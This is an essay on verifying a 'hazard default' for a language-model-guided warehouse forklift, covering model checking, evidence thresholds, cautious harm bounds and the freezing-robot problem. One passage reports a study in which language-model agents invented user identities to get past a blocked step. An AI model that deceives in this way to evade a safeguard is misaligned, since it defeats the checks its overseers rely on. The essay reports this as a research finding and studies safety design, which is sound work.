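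To find out which case they have, engineers need to count joint misses in tests with people in the aisle, since detectors cannot miss a person in an empty one. If n independent trials produce no joint misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.25% therefore takes about 1,200 trials without a joint miss, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extreme reliability some life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

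Some hazards have no physical sensor. Suppose a patient's daughter asks a care robot about his test results, and the hazard is that someone may have promised him to keep them private. Two language models could search his notes, but neither would find a promise that a nurse made aloud and never wrote down. The best second source is the patient himself, because his answer doesn't depend on the notes. If he is asleep, the robot should assume the promise was made and not share the results with his daughter until he wakes and it can ask him.

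## What can be proved once the default is in place

The 2016 agent provably chose the most ethical plan according to its beliefs, but those beliefs could have gaps. The hazard default lets engineers prove more, because the forklift stays out of the aisle when its beliefs have a gap. If they also know how often the core accepts a false clearance, they can prove an upper limit on how often the forklift enters an aisle that contains a listed hazard.

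### The property and why it holds

The property to verify is that whenever the core performs an action, it believes that evidence has ruled out every hazard listed for that action. For an action *a* with the hazard list *L(a)*, that is

$$\Box\,\bigl(A\,a \rightarrow B\,\mathit{ruled\_out}(h)\bigr) \quad \text{for every } h \in L(a)$$

where □ and *B* mean "always" and "the agent believes", as before, and *A* means "the agent performs". For `enter(aisle3)` there are three such formulas, covering people, spills and unstable loads.

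Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, verified a property of the same form for a car's cruise control: whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. They listed the four beliefs that the car's agent could receive from outside, rather than modelling the road or the other traffic. The model checker then tried every combination of these beliefs, including one where the driver brakes and accelerates at once.

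The same method works for the forklift:

1. Engineers list every input that the core can receive. The translator can write anything, but the checklist program passes on only a report, a denial or nothing for each hazard, so the list is finite.
2. The model checker runs the core's own code. Each time the core reads its inputs, the checker splits the run into branches, one for each possible combination.
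3. Whenever the core performs `enter(aisle3)` on any branch, the checker looks for the three clearances among its beliefs.
4. If one is missing, the checker shows the sequence of steps that led there. If no branch has one missing, the property holds.

The proof does not include the translator. It would still hold if engineers replaced the translator with a newer model or somebody fed it a misleading report, because the checker has already tried every input that could result.

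The property should hold because the core performs `enter(aisle3)` only as a step in a plan, and it starts such a plan only if no hazard listed for the aisle counts as present. Under the default, a listed hazard without a clearance always counts as present.

This argument can fail if the program contains something the engineers have forgotten, so the exhaustive check is worth running. Somebody might add a second plan for entering the aisle and leave out the guard. Somebody might also insert a step that lowers the forks after the core checks the guard but before the forklift enters, and the clearance for people could expire before the forks stop moving. The checker would find this sequence, and the engineers could fix it by making the program check the clearances again immediately before entry.

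Dennis and colleagues found faults of this kind in a satellite control program, even though it had already run in simulation and on test hardware. The program had no plans for some badly timed events, such as a thruster failing again just after a repair, so they added the missing plans.

### Why two values per hazard are enough

Exhaustive checks slow down quickly as the number of inputs grows. When no thruster could fail, a check of the satellite program covered 33 states in 10 seconds. When any of three thrusters could fail, it covered 16,609 states and took nearly 80 minutes. The checklist allows three answers per hazard, and each clearance also has a source, an area and a time, so the default might seem to make the forklift's core much harder to check.

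It need not, because the guard depends on only one thing about each hazard:

```
clear(H) :- ruled_out(H), not reported(H).
```

The forklift waits in the same way whether the translator answered "present", the translator answered "unknown", or a clearance has expired. A short program can therefore work out `clear` for each hazard and pass only that yes or no to the plans. Ten hazards then have 1,024 combinations, instead of 59,049 with three values each. The original design also used two values, since the core either held a belief in a hazard or did not.

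The checker can treat each `clear` value as a switch that may flip whenever the core reads its inputs. This covers every combination the real sources could produce, plus some they could not. A property that holds for all of these combinations therefore holds for the real ones, but a reported failure may involve a combination that never occurs. Engineers still have to check the short program that sets these values, but they can do so one hazard at a time. Hazards that also trigger actions, such as the trapped person in the server room, need a separate value for a positive report.

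### From belief to the aisle

For one occasion when the forklift has a job in aisle 3, let *H* be the event that a particular listed hazard is present while the job lasts, *C* that the core believes it ruled out, and *E* that the forklift enters. The verified property means that *E* never happens without *C*. If the forklift enters while the hazard is present, the core must therefore have accepted a false clear:

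$$P(E \cap H) \;\le\; P(C \cap H) \;=\; P(H)\,P(C \mid H)$$

For several hazards, adding up the right-hand sides gives a limit on the chance of entering while any of them is present.

In the original design, the forklift enters whenever it has no report of a hazard. If the translator omits a present hazard with probability *o* and falsely denies it with probability *d*, the corresponding limit is

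$$P(E \cap H) \;\le\; P(H)\,(o + d)$$

Suppose somebody is in the aisle on 10% of occasions, and the translator, the only source of information about people, omits 20% of them and falsely denies the presence of another 1%. The limit for the original design is 0.10 × 0.21, or 2.1% of occasions. With the default it is 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1%, even if every false denial passes the clearance test. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because direct questions can produce false denials that an open instruction would not.

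A second source of clearances would reduce waiting but add its own false clears. A camera that wrongly clears 5% of occupied aisles raises the limit to 0.10 × 0.06, or 0.6%. This limit holds however much the two sources' mistakes overlap. How often both sources wrongly clear the same aisle matters only if the core requires two clearances. The translator's omissions no longer appear in the limit, but they still matter in practice, because a report of Sam would have overridden the camera.

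The step from belief to the aisle depends on three further conditions:

- **The hazard list.** *H* covers only listed hazards.
- **Timing.** A clearance that was true when the core accepted it counts as a false clear if somebody walks in while the forklift is there. A test that checks only the moment of the clearance will therefore underestimate the rate.
- **Actuation.** The forklift has to go where the core sends it and nowhere else.

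Dennis and colleagues had to make similar assumptions to prove that a search robot would actually find a buried person, not just believe it had. They assumed that the robot believes it sees the person if and only if both are in the same grid square, that it is always right about which square it has reached, and that the person does not move. The proof fails without the last assumption.

The forklift is safe if the aisle is clear whenever the core believes it is, which is only half of that "if and only if". The other half, that when the aisle is clear the core comes to believe it, affects only whether the pallets get moved.

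The limit also applies only to what the forklift does, not to everything that happens to Sam. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis and colleagues placed a robot, two people and a hole on a grid of 25 squares. They proved that if the robot believed a person was in danger and believed it had a safe path to them, it would never come to believe that the person had fallen in. They could not prove that nobody would fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. Similarly, the forklift's proof does not rule out a stack falling on Sam while the forklift waits outside.

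### Which errors still let the forklift in

This table compares how the two designs respond to different errors. Unless otherwise noted, Sam is in aisle 3, no source correctly reports him there, and the other listed hazards have valid clearances.

| Error | Original design | With the default |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: the translator outputs nothing about Sam | Enters | Waits, unless another source wrongly clears the aisle |
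| False denial: the translator outputs that nobody is there | Enters | Enters if the denial passes the clearance test |
| Invention: a spill on a dry floor in an empty aisle | Waits needlessly | Waits needlessly |
| Invention: a closed gate that does not exist | Enters | Enters if the gate leads the core to accept a clearance |
| Stale clearance: the aisle was empty at noon, and Sam arrived later | Enters | Waits if the clearance has expired, otherwise enters |
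| Unlisted hazard: a gas leak in an otherwise empty aisle | Enters | Enters, unless the open question brings it up |
| Wrong object: the translator places Sam in aisle 2 | Enters | Waits, because aisle 3 has no clearance |
| Wrong object: the core records a clearance of aisle 2 under aisle 3 | Enters | Enters |

Given the same inputs, the default never sends the forklift into an aisle that the original design would keep it out of, because both designs wait if there is a report and the default also requires clearances. The default helps most with errors that leave the record empty, and much less with errors that fill it with something false. The last row deserves attention from testers because the clearance may be recent, explicit and true of aisle 2.

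### A forklift that never moves

A forklift with a flat battery satisfies the verified property. It is a safety property, meaning that it forbids something, here entering without clearances, and a machine that does nothing breaks no prohibition. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually. Luckcuck and colleagues give the example that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. For the forklift, a natural one is

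$$\Box\,\bigl(G\,\mathit{fetch\_pallet}(\mathit{aisle3}) \rightarrow \Diamond\,A\,\mathit{enter}(\mathit{aisle3})\bigr)$$

where *G* means "the agent has the goal" and ◇ means "eventually".

The model checker will reject this property even if the core has no faults, because it tries every possible input, including an endless run in which no clearance arrives. In that run, the forklift correctly waits for ever.

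Dennis and colleagues had the same difficulty with a second rescue robot, which lifts rubble until its sensors show that a trapped person is clear. They could prove that the robot would form the intention to free the person, but not that it would ever believe the person was free, because its sensors might never show this. They then assumed that once the robot has that intention, it will eventually believe the rubble is clear. With this assumption, they proved that if the robot receives a message about a trapped person, it will eventually believe that the person is free.

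The forklift case needs a slightly stronger assumption, because the clearances expire. Suppose the floor scanner clears the spill every hour on the hour, and the clearance lasts 30 minutes. A supervisor walks the aisle at a quarter to every hour and gives a clearance that lasts five minutes. Both clearances arrive every hour but never hold at the same time, so the forklift never moves. The assumption must therefore be that all the clearances for the action will eventually hold at the same time, with no report outstanding, when the core checks them.

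That puts requirements on people as well as sensors. Reports do not expire, so somebody has to record that Sam has left. The aisle also has to become free at some point, because the forklift should wait for as long as Sam is refitting the shelves there, even if that takes all week.

Without assuming anything about clearances, engineers can prove a weaker property, that the forklift enters the aisle if it has a job there and the core finds every clearance in place when it checks. Dennis and colleagues similarly proved that, if their satellite's manoeuvres always work, the satellite either comes to believe it is in position or never believes it has a plan for getting there. Such proofs help with diagnosis because, if forklifts are queuing at the aisles, the supervisor knows to look for missing clearances or open reports rather than examine the core's plans.

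Even the full liveness property guarantees little, because "eventually" has no deadline. A forklift that takes months to fetch a pallet still satisfies it. Warehouse operators need to know how many minutes their forklifts wait, and they have to measure that.

A system can block most unsafe actions and still finish little of its work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which language-model agents carried out transactions for users. Even when a safeguard blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Some invented user identities to get past a blocked step. The forklift's core has only the plans that its engineers wrote, so it cannot improvise like that and would wait instead. The finding rests on one study, but it is a good reason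 to publish the share of jobs completed alongside any proof of safety.

### Has the proof only moved the problem?

The proof shows that the core obeys its list and its clearance rules, but it assumes that both are correct. A sceptic could fairly object that getting them right was the difficult part. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* accepts this objection as it applies to evidence, noting that such checks of an agent's decisions assume that its sensors are correct.

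An example from Tsai and colleagues shows how a proof could hold while the robot causes damage. Somebody asks a household robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has looped round the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The robot checks that its arm will not touch the pitcher, moves the lamp, and drags the pitcher off the table by the cord. If the hazard list for moving a lamp contains only arm collisions and nearby people, the robot could have sound clearances for both, and the verified property would hold at every step.

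If engineers had listed `cord_caught(lamp)`, the robot would have had no clearance when it could not see where the cord ran, and it would have left the lamp alone. Tsai and colleagues similarly recommend that the robot look from another angle or ask the user, and treat an unresolved fact as unknown instead of safe. But the default only helps with hazards that someone has thought to list, and Tsai and colleagues point out that most filters that check a robot's actions as it moves assume the relevant hazards are already known.

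In 30 trials of CORE, a system that uses camera images to work out where a four-legged robot may safely walk, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place. None came from failing to enforce a correct boundary. Model checking the forklift's core ensures correct enforcement, but it does not rule out the kinds of error that caused CORE's failures.

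Dantas and colleagues also warn about the rules themselves. If a formal model does not mean what its authors intended, a model checker can pass an unsafe plan and give false assurance. They cite a test in which GPT-4o turned written descriptions into formal planning problems. The output was valid in form 96.1% of the time but matched the description only 24.8% of the time. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%.

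Those figures would apply most directly if engineers used a language model to turn the warehouse's safety manual into hazard lists and clearance rules. They come from whole planning problems and an older model, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model would get one short rule wrong. But a person can also write a well-formed rule that means the wrong thing, such as one that treats an aisle as clear of people based on a view of half of it, and the model checker would pass it.

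The remaining assumptions are fewer, and they are named and can be measured. Dennis and colleagues aimed, in part, to make them explicit, arguing that the assumptions in a detailed model of the world tend to be hard for users to find.

The original design depended on its list, its timing and its actuators, and on the translator never omitting a hazard. The default removes only the last of these assumptions, but it was probably the worst, since it had to hold for every sentence that any supervisor might write.

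Each assumption is about something that a named person can be responsible for. The hazard list is a file, the clearance test is a rule with four conditions, and the time limits are numbers. After an accident, investigators could find out which of them had failed.

Most of them are measurable too. Engineers can put people in the aisle and count false clears, and they can test the brakes and steering. They can also keep measuring once the forklift is in use. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* recommends a monitor that compares a running system with what its designers assumed. In the warehouse, a monitor could record every time a person turned up in an aisle that the core had classified as clear, which would reveal at least some false clears.

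The hazard list is the exception. If the clearance test, timing and actuation work as assumed, the full limit is

$$P(\text{enters while any hazard is present}) \;\le\; P(\text{false clear}) + P(\text{unlisted hazard present})$$

and no test built from the list can measure the last term. Accident records help a little. If 3 of the last 60 incidents in similar warehouses involved something missing from the list, the engineers have a rough idea of what they overlooked. Once they add those three hazards, however, the same records will show no gaps, and only new incidents can reveal what is still missing.

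The reply therefore succeeds for the clearance test, timing and actuation, but not for the list of hazards. How much this matters depends on where the machine works. A warehouse aisle has a fixed layout, a limited range of goods and years of incident reports from similar sites, so the risk from unlisted hazards may well be small enough for the proof to be valuable. In a family kitchen, people constantly put familiar objects into new arrangements, and the risk from unlisted hazards could easily exceed all the risks that the proof controls.

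## How sure is sure enough: weighing a missed hazard against a needless stop

A forklift that requires clearances will spend part of its day waiting outside empty aisles. The proof shows that it never enters without them, but not that the added safety is worth the delay. The case for accepting the delay rests on four premises:

1. Missing a hazard costs far more than stopping needlessly.
2. The translator's silence about a hazard is weak evidence that the hazard is absent.
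3. The machine has a safe fallback while it waits.
4. Evidence rules hazards out often enough for the machine to get its work done.

We can test the premises about costs and silence with simple arithmetic. The other two, discussed next, depend on what stopping does in a particular workplace.

### A limit set by two costs

Let *p* be the probability that somebody is in the aisle, given everything the core knows. If the forklift enters, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of hitting somebody. If it waits, the cost is that of one stop. Entering is the cheaper choice only when

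$$p < \frac{c_{\text{stop}}}{c_{\text{harm}}}$$

If hitting somebody is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the forklift should wait whenever the probability of hitting somebody is above a limit of 0.0001. Suppose it ignored that limit and entered 10,000 times at a probability of 0.0005. It would hit about five people, which is as bad as 50,000 needless stops, whereas waiting every time would have meant 10,000 stops.

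In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the equivalent rule for a language model that can either act on its own prediction or pass the decision to a person. No other threshold does as well if the model's probabilities are accurate. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) penalizes holding back only when acting would have been right. Under that rule, the forklift's limit would change from one in 10,000 to one in 10,001.

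The relative weight given to each kind of error is a value judgement. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) built a gate that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse. He set a penalty of 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 1 for asking an unneeded question and 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction, since a person who insists might talk the robot into it. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it when the chance of it being unsafe is below 1 in 19. The forklift's limit is more than 500 times stricter. Derner describes his figures as a preference, not an estimate, and the same is true of the 10,000.

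The premise about costs is convincing for people in an aisle, but it fails for some other hazards that engineers might list. Suppose a puddle would only dirty the tyres, and cleaning them costs as much as 50 stops. The limit is then 1/50, or 2%. If 1% of aisles have a puddle, the forklift should drive in without checking, and puddles don't belong on the list.

### What silence is worth

Suppose that somebody is in aisle 3 on 1% of the occasions when the forklift has a job there. The translator omits 10% of people and never invents any. If it outputs nothing about a person, Bayes' rule gives

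$$P(\text{person} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 0.001$$

The numerator is the chance that somebody is there and the translator omits them. The denominator adds the chance that the aisle is empty. The translator's silence is evidence that nobody is there, because it makes a person's presence ten times less likely, but the remaining probability is still ten times the limit.

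Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the supervisor mentions everyone in the aisle. If the supervisor mentions only half of them and the translator omits a tenth of those, 55% of people go unreported, and silence lowers the probability only from 1% to about 0.55%. Silence alone would be enough only if the supervisor and translator together missed fewer than about one person in 100. A well-kept gate log might meet that standard, so the premise has to be tested for each source.

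An explicit "clear" from a detector is better evidence than silence only if the detector is good. Starting from the same 1% chance of a hazard, a clear from a detector with 5% misses and 5% false alarms leaves a probability of about 0.0005 that a hazard is present. A clear from the calibrated driving monitor of Marques and colleagues, which missed about a tenth of dangers and flagged half of the safe frames, would leave about 0.002. That is weaker evidence of safety than the translator's silence in the first calculation. Frequent false alarms make a clear less informative because the detector is then less likely to give one when the aisle is empty.

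| Evidence | Probability that somebody is there | Below 0.0001? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | No |
| Silence, with 10% of people omitted | 0.001 | No |
| One clear | 0.0005 | No |
| Two independent clears | 0.00003 | Yes |
| Two clears, a tenth of misses sharing a cause | 0.00008 | Yes |
| Two clears, a fifth of misses sharing a cause | 0.00013 | No |
| Two clears from language models with errors correlated at 0.6 | 0.00018 | No |

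The last three rows use the joint miss rates of detectors that are not fully independent. The result changes from "enter" to "wait" once about 14% of each detector's misses share a cause. The core cannot detect this shared cause from the readings, because it receives the same two clears either way.

One clear reading is enough if hitting somebody is less than about 1,900 times as bad as a needless stop, and two independent clear readings are enough up to about 36,000 times. Two managers who put the ratio at 5,000 and 20,000 would therefore choose the same rule. Finding out what the two detectors have in common would help them more than settling the exact ratio.

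Ignoring silence can, however, stop the forklift needlessly. If the translator omits only 10% of people and its errors are independent of the scanner's, silence plus one clear scan leaves a probability of about 0.00005 that someone is there, which is low enough to proceed. A default that gives silence no weight would still make the forklift wait for a second clear scan. But if 55% of people go unreported, the same evidence leaves a probability of about 0.0003, which is too high. Using silence safely requires knowing what supervisors leave out, and few warehouses will have measured that.

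### Trusting the worst plausible theory

Engineers may not know whether a tenth or a fifth of misses share a cause. They can, for example, average over the possibilities or act on the worst one that is still plausible given the data.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues develop the second response. They imagine a committee in which each member has a different theory of the world and an unknown member is right. A vote could go against that member. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of the probability of harm, the true probability can't be higher. In practice, some theories fit the data so badly that they should be excluded, so the method first has to decide which ones to keep.

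It ranks the theories by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \,\in\, \text{kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the bound holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ. The observations do not have to be independent, and the source of the data can change.

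Suppose the engineers give 90% probability to the theory that the forklift's detectors fail independently, in which case two clear readings leave a 0.00003 probability of a hazard. They give the other 10% to the theory that a fifth of the detectors' misses share a cause, which raises that figure to 0.00013. The average is about 0.00004, so the forklift goes in under a policy based on averages. If α is no more than 0.1, the cautious bound keeps the second theory and uses its figure of 0.00013, so the forklift waits. If the engineers had originally given the true theory a probability of at least 10% and wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.005, so the bound would still keep the second theory.

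Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound for independent observations from an unchanging source. It uses the theory for which probability times predicted harm is highest. In the forklift's case, that is the theory of independent failures, so the forklift would go in. They prove only that this bound becomes valid after enough data, and they don't specify how much is enough.

### How cautious the bound proved

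Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds in a simulated game with ten possible actions. Each action gave a random reward whose average depended on a hidden pattern, which the agent had to work out from the rewards it received. A reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the agent had a reason to pursue the same high rewards that could end it. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above a cutoff. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps each.

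With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged over the theories, sometimes with lower rewards and more deaths. The simpler bound was about as conservative as the strict setting, although the game violated the bound's assumption of independent data.

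The guarantee requires a small α, but the guardrail was least useful when α was small. Overcaution is first on the researchers' list of open problems, because a theory can fit all the data and still treat harmless actions as dangerous. The bound also assumes that the true theory is among those considered, so it offers no protection if nobody thought of the actual cause of the detectors' failures.

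Language models show a similar trade-off. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) gives each answer a range of probabilities and lets the model answer only if the bottom of the range is high enough given the stated penalty for a wrong answer. When the penalty for a wrong answer was half the reward for a right one, a Llama model answered 54% of the questions in one test, with 93% accuracy. When the penalty was four times the reward, the model answered only 16%, all correctly.

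Later work is still cautious but uses different rules for blocking an action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes averaging the predicted harm over all plausible explanations, which can still block an action that is dangerous under only some of them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare the odds of harm from acting with the odds of harm from holding back, and block the action only if the difference is too large. This is an improvement wherever waiting is also risky. However, their safety proof concerns predictors that would underestimate harm in a coordinated way. It excludes mistakes caused simply by too little data, such as when a camera model misses somebody crouching behind racking because it has never learned to spot them.

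*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) addresses overcaution by having an agent hand control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes acting risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks to zero over time. It also proves that the agent's own policy does not cause a bad event before a mentor has, provided the event has a simple enough description. A warehouse supervisor could be the mentor, but the paper leaves it to future work to develop versions that a computer could run.

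### The case against a fixed default

A default that always requires two clearances doesn't account for how likely a person was to be there in the first place. If somebody is in the aisle on only one night in 100,000, the probability is below the limit before any detector reports, so the forklift waits unnecessarily. The default also doesn't account for how important the job is. If the pallet holds urgently needed medicine and a stop does 100 times as much harm as usual, the limit rises to 0.01, but the default still requires two clearances.

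Ignoring base rates can also make the default too lax. At a shift change, there might be somebody in the aisle 30% of the time. Two independent clears would leave a probability of about 0.0012 that somebody is there, twelve times the limit, and the default would still send the forklift in. Two clears are enough only when somebody is there less than about 3.5% of the time.

A probability threshold takes all of this into account, and Derner's results show that it can work. He fitted his gate on 432 household instructions, then tested it unchanged on other household instructions and in new settings, including a factory cell and a delivery robot. On the household tests, its average penalty per instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches, such as asking the model directly what to do. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. When the penalties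 change, an operator can enter new ones without refitting anything.

### Where would the probability come from?

If the probability comes from a language model, it may be badly wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how readily they passed decisions to a person. The estimates were too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimate was 38 percentage points too low on one group of loan decisions and 27 too high on one group of toxic comments.

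Smaller models can be worse at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, asked for their confidence as a percentage, gave close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have a fairly accurate internal signal of whether they are right, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Reading that signal may therefore be better than asking the model how confident it is.

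Weighing the consequences of each kind of error is easier than estimating how likely the error is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small Qwen model to work through the comparison step by step, and it made the best choice almost every time when the prompt gave the accuracy for that type of case. Without that figure, the model generated its own estimate and was right about 84% of the time.

The forklift's limit makes calibration much harder, because an error of one percentage point is a hundred times the limit itself. Repeated sampling doesn't solve this. One version of Derner's gate used only a vote of ten answers from the same model. When all ten were "clear", the gate still had to leave some probability for the three other verdicts, and a constant ν, fitted to past data, set how much. If executing an unsafe instruction costs *u*, the gate acts on a unanimous "clear" only when

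$$\nu < \frac{10}{u+4}$$

With *u* at 20, two of the six model set-ups had a fitted ν above this bound, so their gates never executed a clear instruction. In the new settings, one of these gates received 42 unanimous "clear" votes, all correct, and asked a question every time. If *u* were 10,000, the bound would be about 0.001, well below the six gates' ν values, which were fitted to the household instructions and ranged from 0.063 to 0.562. All six would then hold back on every instruction, because ten answers can't show that a risk is below one in 10,000.

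Derner's full gate avoided this by adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. It missed none of 142 unsafe instructions, but its true miss rate could still be about 2%. If 1% of instructions were unsafe, the probability of an unsafe instruction getting through would then be about 0.0002, twice the forklift's limit.

A threshold can also stop working when developers train the model further. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of damage from such training. Choosing a new threshold repairs the decisions if all the model's probabilities have shifted but it still ranks situations correctly by risk, whereas no threshold can repair them if the ranking has changed. A warehouse that updates its model and keeps the old threshold risks both problems. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not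 Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found more generally that checking an agent's actions against predicted consequences helped only with some models and environments, and often reduced the number of tasks the agent finished.

Defenders of a fixed default add that it is easier to verify, which is true but matters less than it sounds. A model checker can handle `p < 0.0001` as easily as a clearance, since each reaches the core's plans as a yes or no. The fixed rule helps more after an accident, because investigators can look for a particular clearance that was false. Under a threshold, the forklift could hit Sam when the stated probability was 0.00008, and one accident would not show whether that number was wrong.

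### Doing the sums in advance

The requirement for two clearances came from a probability calculation in the first place. Engineers took measured error rates, a base rate and a cost ratio, and worked out how much evidence was enough. The critics are right that one answer can't suit every aisle at every hour. The defenders are right that a language model shouldn't supply the probability while the forklift waits at the entrance. Both can have what they want if engineers do the calculation beforehand for a few situations and give the core the resulting rules:

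| Situation | Chance that somebody is there | Clears required | Probability left, independent detectors | Probability left, a tenth of misses sharing a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked aisle at night | 0.1% | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Ordinary working hours | 1% | 2 | 0.00003 | 0.00008 |
| Shift change | 30% | 3 | 0.00006 | 0.0025 |

The base rates should come from counts, such as a month of gate records, and the core should choose the row from the clock and the state of the lock. This adds only a few yes-or-no inputs for the model checker. The cautious bound is also more practical here, because engineers at their desks can compare a few theories about shared failures and use the worst plausible one.

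A live probability threshold is the better policy where mistakes do little harm and happen often enough to provide good data, as they might for a robot that sorts parcels. The fixed rules are safer for rare and severe hazards, because nobody will have enough cases to check a probability of one in 10,000. That check would take about 30,000 cleared entries, even if there were no accidents.

The last row of the table fails badly if even a tenth of misses share a cause. Adding detectors wouldn't help, because the shared cause alone would make all of them miss the same 0.5% of people. At a shift change, the warehouse would do better to lower the base rate by closing the aisle to people before the forklift goes in, or to send the forklift elsewhere until the shift has settled.

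## Paralysis, and stops that cause harm

A standard of evidence that is reasonable for one hazard can still keep a machine stopped, because the machine must rule out every hazard on its list at the same time. The case for the default also depends on the machine being safe while it waits, and in some places it isn't.

### Small delays add up

Suppose engineers list 20 hazards for entering an aisle. All 20 are absent, but the core fails to clear each one 2% of the time. If those failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them blocks the forklift is

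$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

The forklift therefore stops needlessly in a third of its cycles, where a cycle is one run through the list. On a job with ten cycles, it has less than a 2% chance of finishing without a needless stop. This is the share of cycles with a needless stop for other lists and failure rates:

| Absent hazards on the list | Each uncleared 0.1% of the time | 2% | 5% | 9.75% |
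|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 10 | 1% | 18% | 40% | 64% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% | 64% | 87% |
| 40 | 4% | 55% | 87% | 98% |

The last column uses the false alarm rate of two detectors that must both clear the aisle. That rule is reasonable for people alone, but applying it to all 20 hazards would keep the forklift out of 87% of safe aisles. To limit needless stops to 5% of cycles, the core would have to fail to clear each hazard no more than about 0.26% of the time. A translator that asked for more information as often as three of the ClosureBench models did would hardly ever let the forklift move.

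Shared causes of failure usually make needless stops rarer, even though they make missed hazards more dangerous. If one dirty lens causes all the failures, the checks for all 20 hazards fail together, and the forklift stops in only 2% of cycles. But the forklift then stays stopped until somebody cleans the lens, whereas chance failures are often gone by the next cycle. A warehouse should therefore record how long its forklifts stay stopped as well as how often they stop.

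### The freezing robot

Robots that move through crowds had this problem long before anyone connected them to language models. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause called it the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). *Frozone* (2020) defines it as a situation in which the collision-avoidance software finds that every possible velocity may lead to a collision, so the robot halts or wavers back and forth.

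A robot freezes in a crowd because its software predicts where each pedestrian might go, and the predictions spread out with time. Somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second could be anywhere within 4.2 metres of their starting point after three seconds. A single person in the middle of an eight-metre-wide corridor might therefore be in the way of any route through it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls it an uncertainty explosion when the cautious predictions for all the people nearby together cover every path.

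Trautman and Krause argued that even perfect prediction of each person's path would not be enough to prevent paralysis. People get through a crowd by making room for one another. A robot that treats their paths as fixed doesn't account for this, so in a dense enough crowd it finds no gap.

Their remedy was to predict everybody's path jointly, including the robot's own. The method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate probability distribution over paths for each person and for the robot, then multiplies them by a term that penalises near-collisions:

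$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) \;\propto\; \psi(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_R \mid z)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f_i \mid z)$$

Here $f_R$ is the robot's path, $f_i$ is the path of person $i$, $z$ is the observations so far, and $\psi$ is near zero if any two paths come too close. In the most probable combination of paths, everybody usually gives way a little. The robot follows its own path from that combination.

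In 2013, Trautman, Krause and two colleagues reported 488 runs with a robot in a university cafeteria. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as an extended version of their method. So modelling people separately can cause danger as well as delay. In *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, Trautman (2017) says that it makes planners prone to both overcaution and overaggression. However, the joint calculation can require a vast amount of computation. Sampling the options for *n* agents over *T* steps takes on the order of $2^{2nT}$ samples, or about $10^{30}$ for five agents and ten steps. Trautman's later method reduces this to the order of $2^n$.

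Other systems act before the robot gets stuck. Frozone identifies areas where a robot is likely to freeze and steers it around them. The robot in *L2B* (2020) can address pedestrians to clear a path. In *Look Further* (2026), a robot starts moving aside when a person is still eight metres away.

None of this has solved the problem. In robot trials reported in *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), some of the behaviours tested against the researchers' own system kept robots out of people's way but left them short of their goals after 90 seconds. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities or test the robot in crowds denser than those used in development. Their success may not carry over to denser crowds. People may mind the stopping less than engineers do, since *Look Further* cites a study in which people rated a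 robot that stopped as the most polite and most trusted.

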